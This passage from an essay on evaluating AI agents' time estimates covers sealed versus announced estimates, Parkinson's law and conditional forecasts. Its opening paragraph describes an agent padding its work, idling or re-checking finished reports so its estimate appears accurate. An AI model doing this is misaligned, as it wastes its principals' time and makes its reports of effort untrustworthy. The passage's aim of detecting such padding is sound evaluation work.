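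Padding is harder to detect because the finished work may be excellent. An agent's log can show when the result last changed and whether the agent sat idle. If the reports stopped changing after 12 hours and the agent spent the next 18 re-checking them, the evaluator should record both figures. A person's time sheet rarely contains this much detail, which is another reason Parkinson's law has been hard to test.

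### Are sealed estimates realistic?

Critics could object that sealed estimates test a situation that never occurs in real projects. Companies ask for estimates in order to use them, and a forecast that is right only while it stays sealed doesn't help a manager. In the first team's case, a forecast of 10 days would get a perfect score on the sealed test, but every customer who received that forecast would get the work a day late.

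The objection is right about what a customer needs. But a test with visible estimates can't replace the sealed one, because a forecaster with no knowledge may get full marks on it, as would happen with the second team. Similarly, drug trials compare a medicine with a placebo, which no doctor would normally prescribe, to find out how much of the improvement comes from the medicine.

A company also makes some decisions before any estimate can affect the work. When it compares three ways of moving the reports, it wants to know how much work each involves. An agent that estimates 10, 14 and 25 days is useful here even if the chosen job later takes 11. An agent whose estimates come true only because teams fill the time can't help with this choice, because its forecast for the worst option would look as accurate as its forecast for the best one.

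Once the company has chosen, it needs to know what will happen if it announces a particular number. It could ask the agent, "If the team hears 8 days, how long will the work take? What if it hears 12?" For the first team, the right answers are 10 and 12. Each answer is a conditional forecast, and the company scores the one for the number it announced. It has to choose that number partly at random, or it will never test the agent's answers about the others.

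These answers also separate the forecast from the target. If the company needs the work quickly, it may announce 8 days to the team, expect 10 and tell the customer 10. The 8 is a target, so the evaluator should compare the outcome with the agent's conditional forecast of 10. The company also has to check the quality, because the team may have saved time by testing less. This can work only so often, because a team that regularly hears 8 and takes 10 will stop believing the announcements. The conditional forecasts will then need data from new outcomes.
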